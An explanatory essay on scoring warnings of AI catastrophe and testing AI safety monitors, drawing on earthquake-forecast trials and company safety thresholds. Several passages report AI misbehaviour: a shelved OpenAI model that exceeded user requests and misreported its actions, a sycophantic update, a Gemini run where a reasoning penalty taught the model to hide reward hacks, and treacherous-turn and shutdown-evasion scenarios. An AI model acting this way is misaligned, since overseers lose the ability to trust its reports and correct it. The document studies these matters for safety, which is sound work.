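Nobody can state a detection rate for warnings of an AI catastrophe that has never happened, because there are no hits or misses to count.

The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety. If a catastrophe has the same chance *p* every year, the chance of *n* years in a row without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. No AI system seized power in the four years after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but even if the yearly chance were 53%, four years would pass without a takeover 5% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the record rules out only yearly chances above 53%. It is even weaker evidence about next year, because AI systems are far more capable now than in 2022.

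People can score a probability that a forecaster states in advance. She can give one for the catastrophe itself and others for smaller events that she expects to see first.

### Two scores for a probability

The two usual scores both compare the stated probability *p* with what happened:

- **Brier score** = (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.
- **Logarithmic score** = −ln(the probability given to what actually happened).

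Lower is better for both. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, explain that both scores are *proper*, which means that a forecaster gets the best score on average by stating what she really believes. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If she believes the probability is *q* and states *p*, she expects a score of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

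which is lowest when *p* = *q*. Without the square, honesty would not pay. A forecaster who believed in a 10% chance would expect a score of 0.1 + 0.8*p*, so she would do best to state zero.

Suppose one forecaster gives a 5% chance that a certain event will happen within three years, and another gives 50%:

| | Forecast of 5% | Forecast of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if nothing happens | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
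| Brier score if the event happens | 0.9025 | 0.25 |
| Logarithmic score if nothing happens | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Logarithmic score if the event happens | 3.00 | 0.69 |

If three years pass without the event, the first forecaster's Brier score will be a hundred times better than the second's, but this is little reason to believe her. She gave that outcome a 95% chance and the second forecaster gave it 50%, so the evidence favours her by only 1.9 to 1. Someone who had trusted them equally should now put a 66% chance on the first forecaster being right. If the event does happen, the evidence favours the second by 10 to 1, though events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen.

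The two scores differ most for very small probabilities. If one expert puts a disaster at one in 1,000, another puts it at one in 100,000, and it happens, their Brier scores are both about 1, but their logarithmic scores are 6.9 and 11.5. A forecast of zero would get an infinite logarithmic penalty. The logarithmic score is therefore better suited to disputes about how unlikely a catastrophe is.

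### What shorter forecasts add

Splitting the three years into twelve quarters provides no extra evidence if nothing happens. Spread evenly, the two forecasts amount to 0.43% and 5.6% a quarter. Each quiet quarter favours the lower forecast by about 1.055 to 1, and over twelve quarters these ratios multiply to the same 1.9. The only gain is that people can start comparing the forecasters earlier.

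More evidence comes from other events about which the forecasters disagree. Suppose they also answer twelve questions about the coming year, such as whether an AI agent will copy itself to an outside server without permission. The first forecaster gives each event a 10% chance and the second gives it 40%. If *k* of the twelve happen, the odds in favour of the second forecaster are

(0.4 / 0.1)^*k* × (0.6 / 0.9)^(12 − *k*)

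The odds are 10 to 1 in her favour if four events occur, and about 22 to 1 against her if only one does. One year of these questions can distinguish the two forecasters much better than three quiet years can. The logarithm of these odds is the difference between the forecasters' total logarithmic scores.

Like the binomial test, the calculation assumes that the events are independent, so several questions about the same weakness add little more information than one. The questions also have to be relevant. None of the twelve tests whether misbehaviour can grow into a catastrophe, so a forecaster may understand how often agents misbehave and still be wrong about the risk of catastrophe.

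### The forecaster's dilemma

People seldom score forecasts this way. They usually wait until a disaster has happened and then ask who saw it coming. Lerch and colleagues collected headlines that reflect this habit, including "He told us so" about an economist who had predicted the financial crisis of 2008. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, and sentenced each to six years in prison. The scientists were acquitted on appeal, and the Supreme Court confirmed their acquittal in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence of two years for the official.

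Judging forecasters only on disasters rewards those who always predict one. Suppose a disaster has a 5% chance each year and happens once in 20 years. A careful forecaster says 5% every year and an alarmist says 90%. In the year of the disaster, the alarmist's Brier score (lower is better) is 0.01 and the careful forecaster's is 0.90. Over all 20 years, the alarmist averages 0.77 and the careful forecaster 0.05.

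Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the same effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise. The best possible forecaster knew the predictable part. An "extremist" also knew it but always added 2.5, which made his forecasts far too high. Over all cases, the extremist's mean squared error was 6.96, compared with 0.67 for the best forecaster. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 compared with 2.12.

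Checking forecasts only after a disaster happens creates a problem called the forecaster's dilemma. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the resulting incentive to exaggerate. An exaggerated forecast brings great credit if the disaster happens and no penalty if it doesn't, because nobody then checks the forecast. The remedy is to group cases by forecast instead of by outcome, for example by collecting every event to which a forecaster gave about a 10% chance and seeing whether roughly one in ten happened.

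For a catastrophe that has never happened, the bias currently favors forecasters who dismiss the risk. Every year available for scoring has been quiet, so someone who has always put the chance of an AI takeover at zero has perfect marks on both scores. That record is no better evidence of skill than an alarmist's record when only disasters are scored.

### A coin flip within three years

On 9 November 2026 Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened a series of public lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He meant that AI systems pursuing goals would run the world as humans do today, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He found it hard to say what "high" meant,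 but he thought the chance was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as rapidly as possible.

In an interview a week later (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he described the risk of a takeover over the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. The two statements are consistent, since a 50% chance over three years is about 21% a year if spread evenly. He also gave about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost everything, would arrive within a year if developers did not slow down.

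This is more specific than most public warnings, but several things would have to be added before anyone could score it:

- **An exact probability.** The headline of Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, turns his words into a single figure. Yet 4% is also "more like" 10% than 1% if one compares ratios.
- **A test for the condition.** The coin flip applies only if development continues at full speed. Christiano would have to say what would count as slowing down, for instance a six-month halt in training at any leading company, and give a second probability for that case.
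- **A test for the event.** "Running the world" needs observable signs, such as AI systems keeping control of a government's computers for a month against its orders, and somebody to judge them. After a real takeover, there might be nobody able to do so.

Even an exact version would take a long time to test by itself. Suppose Christiano said 10% every year and a critic said 1%. Each quiet year would favour the critic by 0.99 / 0.90, or 1.1 to 1, so the critic would need 32 quiet years to reach odds of 20 to 1. The forecast of superintelligence is more useful, because its arrival within the year would favour Christiano by 11 to 1 over a critic who had said 3%, and its absence would favour the critic by about 1.5 to 1.

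Christiano also claimed to see precursors, saying in Toronto that recent months had brought "roughly the things we might expect to see shortly before something really bad". According to Constantin, Christiano was impressed by the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month, and by evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. The weight of such signs depends on how often they would appear if no catastrophe were coming. Both would also be likely if AI advanced quickly and safely, so they are better evidence that superintelligence is near than that it will take over.

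A warning like this can also prevent its own test if people act on it. Lerch and colleagues mention that the marketing researchers Ehrman and Shugan had used the phrase "forecaster's dilemma" in 1995 for forecasts that influence the outcome. A tornado warning has no effect on the tornado, but if governments heed Christiano and slow AI development, the condition behind his coin flip no longer holds, and an uneventful 2029 would not be evidence against him.

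He could still be right. Disagreement about how to recognise a catastrophe doesn't make it less likely, and the cost-loss rule can justify precautions at probabilities far below 50%. The Parkfield forecast had a date and a stated confidence, so everyone could see that it had failed, but the earthquake still came in 2004 and would have hit a town that had ignored the danger. However, someone whose warnings can't be scored cannot build up a record, so listeners have to judge the reasoning directly, and most of them are poorly placed to do so.

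### Thresholds that are supposed to give notice

Several AI companies have promised to watch for dangerous capabilities and respond before these cause harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, defines critical capability levels, at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards. An early-warning evaluation raises an alert when a model might reach such a level before the next round of tests. The company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

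The claimed lead time is therefore about one testing interval, and it ends when the model reaches the critical level, not when harm occurs. An alert would be a false alarm if the next round of testing found the model still below that level. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the alert for cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind thought it possible that revisions in the next few months would reach the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, had not reached it. Without a stated probability, one such case cannot show that the alert was badly set, but a count of alerts and outcomes over several years could.

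Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a threshold for the pace of research because AI systems might speed up the work of building better AI systems until safety measures can't keep up. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one way to meet the threshold is for the company to "observe or expect" progress at double the rate it would see without significant help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest that the company has sustained over an extended period without such help, and automation must plausibly be a substantial cause. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If models normally improve ninefold in effective compute each year, they would have to improve about 81-fold in a year.

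Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 10 November, when the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes its announcement that Anthropic had met the threshold based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the trend.

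#### How early was the alarm?

An early alarm is possible because expectations can trigger the threshold, whereas benchmark results measure research that is already finished. Anthropic has admitted in a filing that it once recognised a significant acceleration only after it had happened. But the filing doesn't state which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, so the alarm has no stated lead time.

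The announcement may even have been late. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised an earlier Anthropic report for missing the possibility of substantial acceleration. METR later examined confidential data from the company. In November, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an "early warning threshold". If they crossed it by 15 July, the announcement came at least 118 days after the onset. According to Zinner, most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

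The measurements are too imprecise to settle this. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises METR's estimates for October. Most of the METR team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but neither 1.3 times nor three times would have surprised them. A composite of many benchmarks gave 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for measurement error alone. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. A slow period before October 2025 may also have made the later speed-up look larger, which matters because the policy requires a comparison with the fastest earlier progress.

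Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Four days before Anthropic's announcement, Ajeya Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted version, and relied on the public report and the wording of the policy.

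Numerical forecasts of the speed-up are easier to score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Judging by METR's central estimate, his forecast was much too low, although the top of his range is just within what METR considered unsurprising.

#### What would count as a false alarm

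If the threshold is a forecast that progress will double, the alarm is false when progress fails to double by a certain date. Anthropic has given no date, so nobody can yet call the alarm false. The alarm would also be false if progress doubled for a reason other than AI, such as a large increase in computing power. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the speed-up and attributed roughly 80% of it to AI, though that figure was a subjective estimate.

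If a model crosses a threshold meant to warn of catastrophe and no catastrophe follows, the alarm may have been false, or the company's safeguards may have prevented the harm. A company can also erase false alarms from the record after the fact. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects a company whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to modify the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. If it did, nobody could learn from the false alarm how to set the next threshold.

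How many false alarms a company can tolerate depends on what it does in response to an alarm. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development, study ambitious security measures and test its models for bad intentions. These steps are a small burden compared with a catastrophe, so a much more sensitive threshold could be worthwhile. The policy also suggests that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds may be sensible. Its stricter recommendations for the whole industry would be far more burdensome, and Anthropic does not commit to following them on its own.

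### From small failures to large ones

When a catastrophe has no precedent, people often point to smaller failures as a sign that it is coming. Seismologists can make such an argument with numbers. In most regions, earthquakes follow the Gutenberg-Richter law,

log₁₀ *N* = *a* − *b* × *M*

where *N* is the number of earthquakes of at least magnitude *M* in a given period, *a* describes how active the region is, and *b* is close to 1. If a region has 100 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more each year, it should have about one of magnitude 6 or more each year and one of magnitude 7 or more every ten years. The law doesn't indicate when the next one will come, and it fails for magnitudes too large for the region's faults.

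AI incidents have no agreed measure of size equivalent to earthquake magnitude. A chatbot that encourages a suicide, an agent that deletes a database and a model that deceives its testers differ in kind, so it is unclear which is the largest. No known law connects the frequency of such incidents with that of an AI takeover.

Money would provide a scale, but extrapolation would still be fragile, because underreporting of small incidents makes large ones look more common than they are. Suppose that each year AI causes 1,000 incidents that cost at least $1 million, and that 100 of these cost at least $10 million. If incidents keep getting ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in cost, a trillion-dollar incident should happen about once in 1,000 years. Now suppose that only 200 of the 1,000 incidents become public, including all 100 of the larger ones. Incidents would then seem to get only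 two times rarer with each tenfold increase, and the same calculation would predict about three trillion-dollar incidents a year.

The pattern would also have to remain stable. Faults change little in a human lifetime, whereas companies replace their models every few months and give them new tools and more users. Developers also try to fix each failure they see. They will then see fewer small failures whether they have removed the cause or only taught the model to avoid getting caught, but the danger falls only if they have removed the cause.

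In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme version of this, which he called a treacherous turn. An AI system that sought power would have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to succeed. Small failures would then be absent just when the risk was highest, the opposite of what Gutenberg and Richter's law would suggest.

Individual failures can still be valuable evidence of what AI systems are able and inclined to do. One case of a model deceiving its testers refutes the claim that such models never deceive. But this removes only one objection to a forecast of catastrophe. It doesn't show how often catastrophes would happen, because that also depends on steps that no small failure has included.

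### Fire alarms and warning shots

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in the 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no event would make everyone agree that human-level AI was close. He began with a psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who ignored it. He reasoned that a fire alarm both warns people of a fire and lets them leave without fear of looking foolish, because they know everyone else has heard it too.

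Yudkowsky accepted that there would be warning signs, but expected that people could always argue about what they meant. Even experts can misjudge how close they are to a breakthrough. In his account, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran the first one himself.

Other writers on AI safety now think that "warning shots", visible failures well short of catastrophe, may come first. They point out that models' abilities are uneven, so a model might overestimate itself and attempt something it can't finish. Companies also retrain and replace their models frequently, so a model with goals of its own might act too early rather than lose its chance. If progress slows or stalls, there will be more time for partial failures before any system is capable of a takeover.

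These arguments weaken the case that a dangerous AI would always wait, but they rest on guesses about how such a system would reason. They are also compatible with Yudkowsky's essay, which is mainly about whether people would agree on what a sign means. People could still disagree about a real warning shot. Some of the same writers doubt that politicians and the public would respond to anything less than many deaths or great economic damage.

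The reaction to METR's findings in November 2026 fits Yudkowsky's expectation fairly well. Cotra called the report the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years. Mowshowitz was just as worried but thought it mostly confirmed what the companies had already been saying. Christiano took it as one reason for AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they had better security, and admitted that few people shared his view. This is not a decisive test, because the redactions left more room for disagreement than a public disaster would.

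Someone who believes that only a frightening incident will persuade governments may also be tempted to present a contrived laboratory result as a warning shot. If enough of these turn out to be harmless, people may pay less attention to the next, although research on tornado warnings is divided on how strong that effect is. To avoid this, a group could agree beforehand on what counts as a warning shot and how governments or companies should respond. The definition might include, for example, an AI agent that evades shutdown by its operator for more than a day outside a test.

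## Testing a warning on failures that have not happened yet

Seismologists now test earthquake forecasts prospectively, which means they fix every rule first and then score the forecasts on later earthquakes. Agreeing in advance on what counts as a warning shot is a small version of the same practice. Seismologists took decades to organise such tests, and AI developers can copy most of the arrangements.

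### How seismologists organised forward tests

Seismologists used to test their own forecasts, but these tests were seldom conclusive, for reasons Jordan and colleagues describe. Few research groups had the money or patience to run a test for years. Their journal articles usually left out details that outsiders needed to check the results. The groups also kept improving their methods, so critics never had a fixed version to evaluate, and rival groups sometimes measured magnitude on different scales.

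The Southern California Earthquake Center and the US Geological Survey therefore set up a contest, the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) test. Sachs, Lee and colleagues, in *Implications of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models test of earthquake forecasts*, call it the first competitive comparison of prospective earthquake forecasts. The test covered California from the start of 2006 to the end of 2010. The organisers divided the area into 7,682 cells, a tenth of a degree on a side, and competitors stated how many earthquakes they expected in each.

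An international partnership then turned this into a permanent system, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP). Its experiments work as follows:

1. The organisers choose the region, the earthquake catalogue that will supply the outcomes, and the statistical tests. They keep all three unchanged until the experiment ends.
2. Researchers lodge a forecasting model with a testing centre, preferably as working source code. They may tune it on past earthquakes, but those earthquakes don't count towards its score.
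3. The centre runs the model. Its authors can't alter it after the start, and any method for updating the forecasts has to be part of what they lodged.
4. The centre scores all the models on the same earthquakes without the authors' involvement. Anyone who reruns the experiment later should get the same results.

By June 2018, CSEP was evaluating more than 400 models and model versions at four testing centres, according to the *Preface to the Focus Section on the Collaboratory* (2018).

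### What the trials found

The clearest lesson for people who build monitors comes from a set of earthquake forecasts that looked good in hindsight. The best long-term forecast in the RELM test, called HKJ, was a smoothed map of small past earthquakes. Rhoades and colleagues tried to improve it by multiplying it by competitors' maps, some based on faults or on how the ground stretches. They fitted these hybrids to the earthquakes of the RELM period, which numbered only 31 in the whole region.

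CSEP compares such forecasts by their information gain per earthquake:

gain = average of ln(model's rate / benchmark's rate) − (model's total − benchmark's total) / number of earthquakes

The average runs over the cells where earthquakes occurred, and the totals are each forecast's expected number of earthquakes. The second term prevents a model from scoring better just by raising its rates everywhere. If the benchmark's expected total is 40 earthquakes, 40 happen, and a model doubles every benchmark rate, its gain is 0.69 − 1 = −0.31.

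In retrospective tests, five of the 16 hybrids were significantly better than HKJ, even after a penalty for their fitted parameters. One had a gain of more than 0.5 in southern California. If both models forecast the same total number of earthquakes, a gain of 0.5 means that the hybrid gave a typical earthquake about 1.65 times the rate that HKJ did. Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California*, then scored the hybrids on the 40 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more that struck between 2011 and 2020. None was significantly better than HKJ. The researchers think the relationships between the maps changed over time.

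The hybrids were built carefully, with a sensible statistical penalty and a fit that used none of the 40 new earthquakes. An AI developer who tunes a monitor on 31 failures should expect its results on new failures to be at least as disappointing.

Some forecasts have passed forward tests. The morning after the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, Italy's geophysics institute began issuing experimental 24-hour forecasts of aftershocks. Jordan and colleagues report that these forecasts followed the aftershocks with significant skill. In *Evaluation of a Decade-Long Prospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in Italy*, Iturrieta, Bayona and colleagues found that the best long-term models used more than a century of earthquake records and information about faults. The models' ranking was stable over the ten years, although none adequately described how earthquakes cluster. Fault information may not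 give the same advantage in California, where a hazard map that included it did not significantly beat a smoothed map of past earthquakes.

The largest test of short-term forecasts ran in California from August 2007 to August 2018. Its 27 models produced more than 50,000 forecasts for the following day. During the test, 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more occurred. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* reports that about a quarter of the models were consistent with the number of earthquakes, two-thirds with their locations and 95% with their magnitudes. Newer models tended to do better.

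"Consistent" means only that a test found no significant mismatch. The magnitude result is also less impressive than it looks, because forecasters commonly use the same Gutenberg-Richter law to divide earthquakes among magnitudes. Bayona and colleagues left the magnitude test out of their study of hybrids for this reason. The test of the number of earthquakes is more informative, and three-quarters of the models failed it.

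Bayona, Serafini and colleagues report in *Supplementary material to "Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency"* that the trial permanently lost some forecasts to system failures and had to retire one model because of a software licence. For earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more, their comparisons with HKJ cover two periods with only 13 earthquakes in total. Even a decade of daily forecasts can therefore provide little evidence about how well models forecast the large earthquakes that people most want to predict.

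*A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) describes the surviving forecasts, which are now public, so researchers can compare new models with them. *Evaluation of 10 Years of UCERF3-ETAS Next-day Forecasts* (Serafini, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports that one newer model, UCERF3-ETAS, outperformed all of them in most periods. That is promising, but the comparison was retrospective, and the hybrids had also looked promising in retrospective tests.

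### What to fix before the test

AI developers have begun to adopt similar rules. Gao wants every claim for a monitor to specify eight things: what the monitor predicts, what information was available, which cases count as the same case, when the monitor's score is taken, what unit an alarm applies to, which rival method the monitor must beat, how the threshold was chosen, and what burden the alarms impose.

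The rule about identical cases is easy to break. In Gao's data on refusals, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data. The overlap did little harm, but showing that required scoring the other 762 requests separately. On those, the monitor detected 71% of refusals at its 5% setting, compared with 72% on the full set.

Gao also ran the AgentDojo test only once, although earlier results had suggested that the model's internal activations would add nothing to what an observer could already see. Of 1,190 planned attempts, 25 did not finish, and Gao did not replace them. The test ended with 38 unsafe cases instead of the required 40. A few more attempts might have produced the missing two, but they would also have let Gao choose when to stop, so Gao reported the shortfall.

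Gao's list and CSEP's rules together make a form that a developer can fill in before a test. In the example, an invented company wants to test a monitor on an agent that edits customer records.

| Fix beforehand | The company's choice |
|---|---|
| Failure and onset | The agent changes a record outside its task; the first such change is the onset |
| Cases | The next 2,000 runs, each counted once however many alarms it has |
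| System | Named versions of the model, its instructions and its tools |
| Information | The agent's steps up to that moment, without engineers' notes |
| Alarm rule | One threshold, set on earlier runs with a false-alarm budget of 5% |
| Clock | An alarm is in time if it comes at least five minutes before the onset |
| Rivals | No alarms, a review of every run, random alarms, and an alarm after two failed tool calls in a row |
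| Values | A review costs 1 and an averted failure is worth 10 |
| Scoring | Two people who cannot see the alarms decide which runs failed and when |
| Missing data | Crashed runs stay in the count, with a separate report of their number |
| End | The test stops after 2,000 runs, whatever the results so far |

The scorers should not see the alarms, because someone who knows that an alarm sounded at step 12 will probably look harder for a mistake just after it. The company should also give a dated copy of the form to someone outside the team. If it later finds an error in the form, it can publish the correction and the results under both versions. Gao did something similar after correcting how the monitor treats scores exactly equal to the threshold, though the correction altered no decision.

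A public forecaster can use a shorter version that states an event, a deadline, a probability and a judge. She can leave out the threshold, but she needs to say what happens to the forecast if its conditions aren't met.

### When people act on the warning

A company that believes a warning of an AI failure can often prevent the failure by stopping the system, and the warning then looks like a false alarm. Earthquake forecasts do not have this problem, because believing a forecast does not affect whether the earthquake happens.

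In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing it. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company had planned an October release and cancelled it after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing. The tests found that the model could do more than a user had asked for and then misreport its own actions, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

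The test results are direct evidence that the model sometimes behaved badly. That it would have seriously harmed customers is a prediction, which can't be checked because OpenAI shelved the model. A lack of incidents in October is therefore no evidence that OpenAI was too cautious or that it prevented a disaster. A later model that causes no trouble won't test the prediction either, because it is a different model.

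Researchers can see the outcome mainly when a company overrules a warning. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update in April 2025 despite its testers' unease, so the public could see that the update was sycophantic. Companies are more likely to overrule weak warnings than strong ones, so a record of overruled warnings will probably make pre-release testing look less reliable than it is.

The distortion can be large for a monitor in daily use. The agent monitor from the earlier examples watches 1,000 runs, of which 50 would fail. It flags 40 of those and 95 healthy runs. Suppose reviews prevent 36 of the 40 flagged failures. The company's records will then show 4 hits, 10 misses and 131 apparent false alarms, 36 of which were prevented failures. The false-alarm ratio will appear to be 97% instead of 70%, and the detection rate 29% instead of 80%. If engineers retrain the monitor on these records,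 they will train it to treat the alarms that prevented failures as mistakes.

Records can also make a monitor look more accurate than it is. If the company stops every flagged run and counts each stopped run as a failure, every alarm will be a hit, even those on runs that were going well.

### Finding out what would have happened

The simplest remedy is to run the monitor silently. It records its alarms, but nobody sees them until the outcomes are known. The company keeps all its other safeguards and decides beforehand how to count failures that those safeguards stop. This yields a complete two-by-two table of alarms against failures, but it can't show whether people would have responded well to the alarms.

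Random assignment tests both the warning and the response to it. Each time the monitor raises an alarm, a program randomly assigns the run to be reviewed by an engineer or left alone. Suppose 100 runs are reviewed and 100 are not. If 40 of the unreviewed runs fail and only 10 of the reviewed ones do, about 60% of the alarms were false, and review prevented about three-quarters of the failures that would otherwise have occurred in the reviewed runs.

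A company that doesn't want to ignore half its alarms can ignore a tenth and give each of those runs ten times the weight. The estimate is still unbiased but much less precise. If 40 of 100 unreviewed runs fail, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is roughly 30% to 50%, but if 8 of 20 fail, it is roughly 19% to 64%.

The program has to choose which runs to review before anyone looks at them. If engineers could move the runs that worried them most into review, the unreviewed runs would be the safer ones and the comparison would be invalid.

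The last remedy is to replay saved runs, which nobody can do with a geological fault. The easiest way is to feed the monitor old records of uninterrupted runs. This is quick, but the test counts as prospective only if nobody used those records to design the monitor, and the old tasks may differ from current ones.

A developer can also restore a run to the moment of the alarm and let the agent continue in a sealed copy of its environment. Repeating this 20 times gives an estimate of the chance of failure from that point, while a real run gives only one outcome. The K2 team provided an unplanned example when it repeatedly tried to get past a loss spike in its training run. OpenAI could likewise study GPT-6.1 Astra on simulated tasks without exposing customers to it.

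The copy must closely resemble the real environment, because an agent may behave differently if the simulated customers never reply or if it can tell that it is in a test. A replay must also follow the same rules as the real system. Gao scored monitors on ten attempts at each task and points out that a system that stops at the first alarm would never make some of those attempts. A company that plans to stop its agents at the first alarm needs a separate test.

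### When silence would be unethical

It is reasonable to keep a new monitor silent when a failure would waste some computing time or produce a bad draft that someone will check anyway. Nobody yet knows whether its alarms are reliable, and acting on them could interrupt useful work.

Withholding an alarm to test it is wrong when a person could be seriously hurt, someone could prevent it, and there is already good reason to believe the alarm. A company should not watch a chatbot encourage a suicidal user to find out whether its monitor was right. The same applies to irreversible damage, such as an agent deleting a hospital's only copy of its records. The people at risk have usually not agreed to take part in an experiment, and many don't know one exists.

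Random assignment is easier to defend when the company doesn't know whether responding helps. It could act on every alarm above a high score and randomise only the uncertain ones below it. Someone outside the team should also review the results partway through, with the power to end the trial if the alarms prove reliable. By the cost-loss rule, once an alarm is right often enough to justify the response, withholding that response is expected to lose more than it saves, and the loss grows with each further alarm.

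For failures that could kill many people, replay and simulation are the only acceptable tests, because testing the monitor on a real failure would mean letting the disaster happen. Replay and simulation do leave more doubt about how the monitor will perform in real use.

### Signals that expire

Seismologists can spend ten years on a test because the fault they are studying will be much the same at the end. Gertsik and colleagues list the assumptions of earthquake forecasting, and the first is that the relationship between precursors and earthquakes stays constant, so past experience applies to the future. They add that this is only approximately true, since moving plates eventually change the system, but it can hold for long periods.

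AI companies replace their models every few months. A probe that reads one model's internal activations may be useless on the next, which may store the same information differently. Changes in tools or customers can also alter how a failure looks from outside. De Negri and colleagues' probes for repetition loops gave much less early warning on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, even though the models had not changed.

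Unlike a geological fault, a language model can also change because it is being watched, if its developers use what they see to train it. Suppose a monitor reads the reasoning a model writes before its answer and raises an alarm when the model mentions a plan to cheat. If training then penalises such mentions, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it.

Google saw the second result after mistakenly applying a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning during a training run. Reward hacking means earning a high mark in training without doing the task properly. Dragan and Popa (2026) describe the run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, and Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

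| Over the course of training | Change |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

An engineer who counted only the suspicious terms would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, but judging by the solutions, it appeared to have grown. Someone who read the reasoning perfectly could have caught at most 89% of the hacks at the start of training and 64% at the end.

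Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer computed from the reasoning. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. The affected run was small and was not part of any model Google released, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

Developers can cause the same problem without training on the signal. Suppose they have ten versions of a model that all cheat equally often but differ in how often they mention it. If they release the version that sets off the fewest alarms, they will have chosen the one that most often cheats without mentioning it.

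A signal can also become unreliable before anyone can check it. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures this ability did not exist yet.

### When to test again

CSEP does not let a revised model inherit the score of the old one, and AI developers should treat a monitor and the system it watches in the same way. A monitor needs a new test after any of these changes:

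- the company replaces the model or trains it further;
- the agent gets new instructions, tools or permissions;
- the users or their tasks change noticeably;
- someone changes the threshold, the monitor's inputs or the definition of the failure;
- developers use the alarms, or anything closely related to them, to train a model or to choose between models.

If only the response changes, for example because reviews now take ten minutes instead of five, the company can keep the recorded alarms and recalculate how many came in time.

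A drop in the number of alarms is also a reason to test again, because it may mean that the system has improved or that the signal has stopped working. To find out which, the developer has to check some of the runs that raised no alarm for failures. It also helps to keep a second monitor that nobody uses in training or in choosing models, since it is less likely to fail for the same reason as the first.

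Retesting is practical only if failures are frequent. If one run in 20 fails, 2,000 runs will produce about 100 failures, which a busy company can collect in days. If one in 10,000 fails, collecting 100 failures takes about a million runs, and the company may have replaced the model before the test is over. It then has to rely on replays and on failures it deliberately provokes, which may not resemble the real ones.

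### One test scored in full

The invented company now runs its test. It keeps the monitor silent so that reviews don't change the outcomes. Of the 2,000 runs, 100 fail:

| | Failing runs | Healthy runs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged before the onset, in time to act | 45 | – |
| Flagged before the onset, too late to act | 15 | – |
| Flagged after the onset | 15 | – |
| Flagged, no failure | – | 95 |
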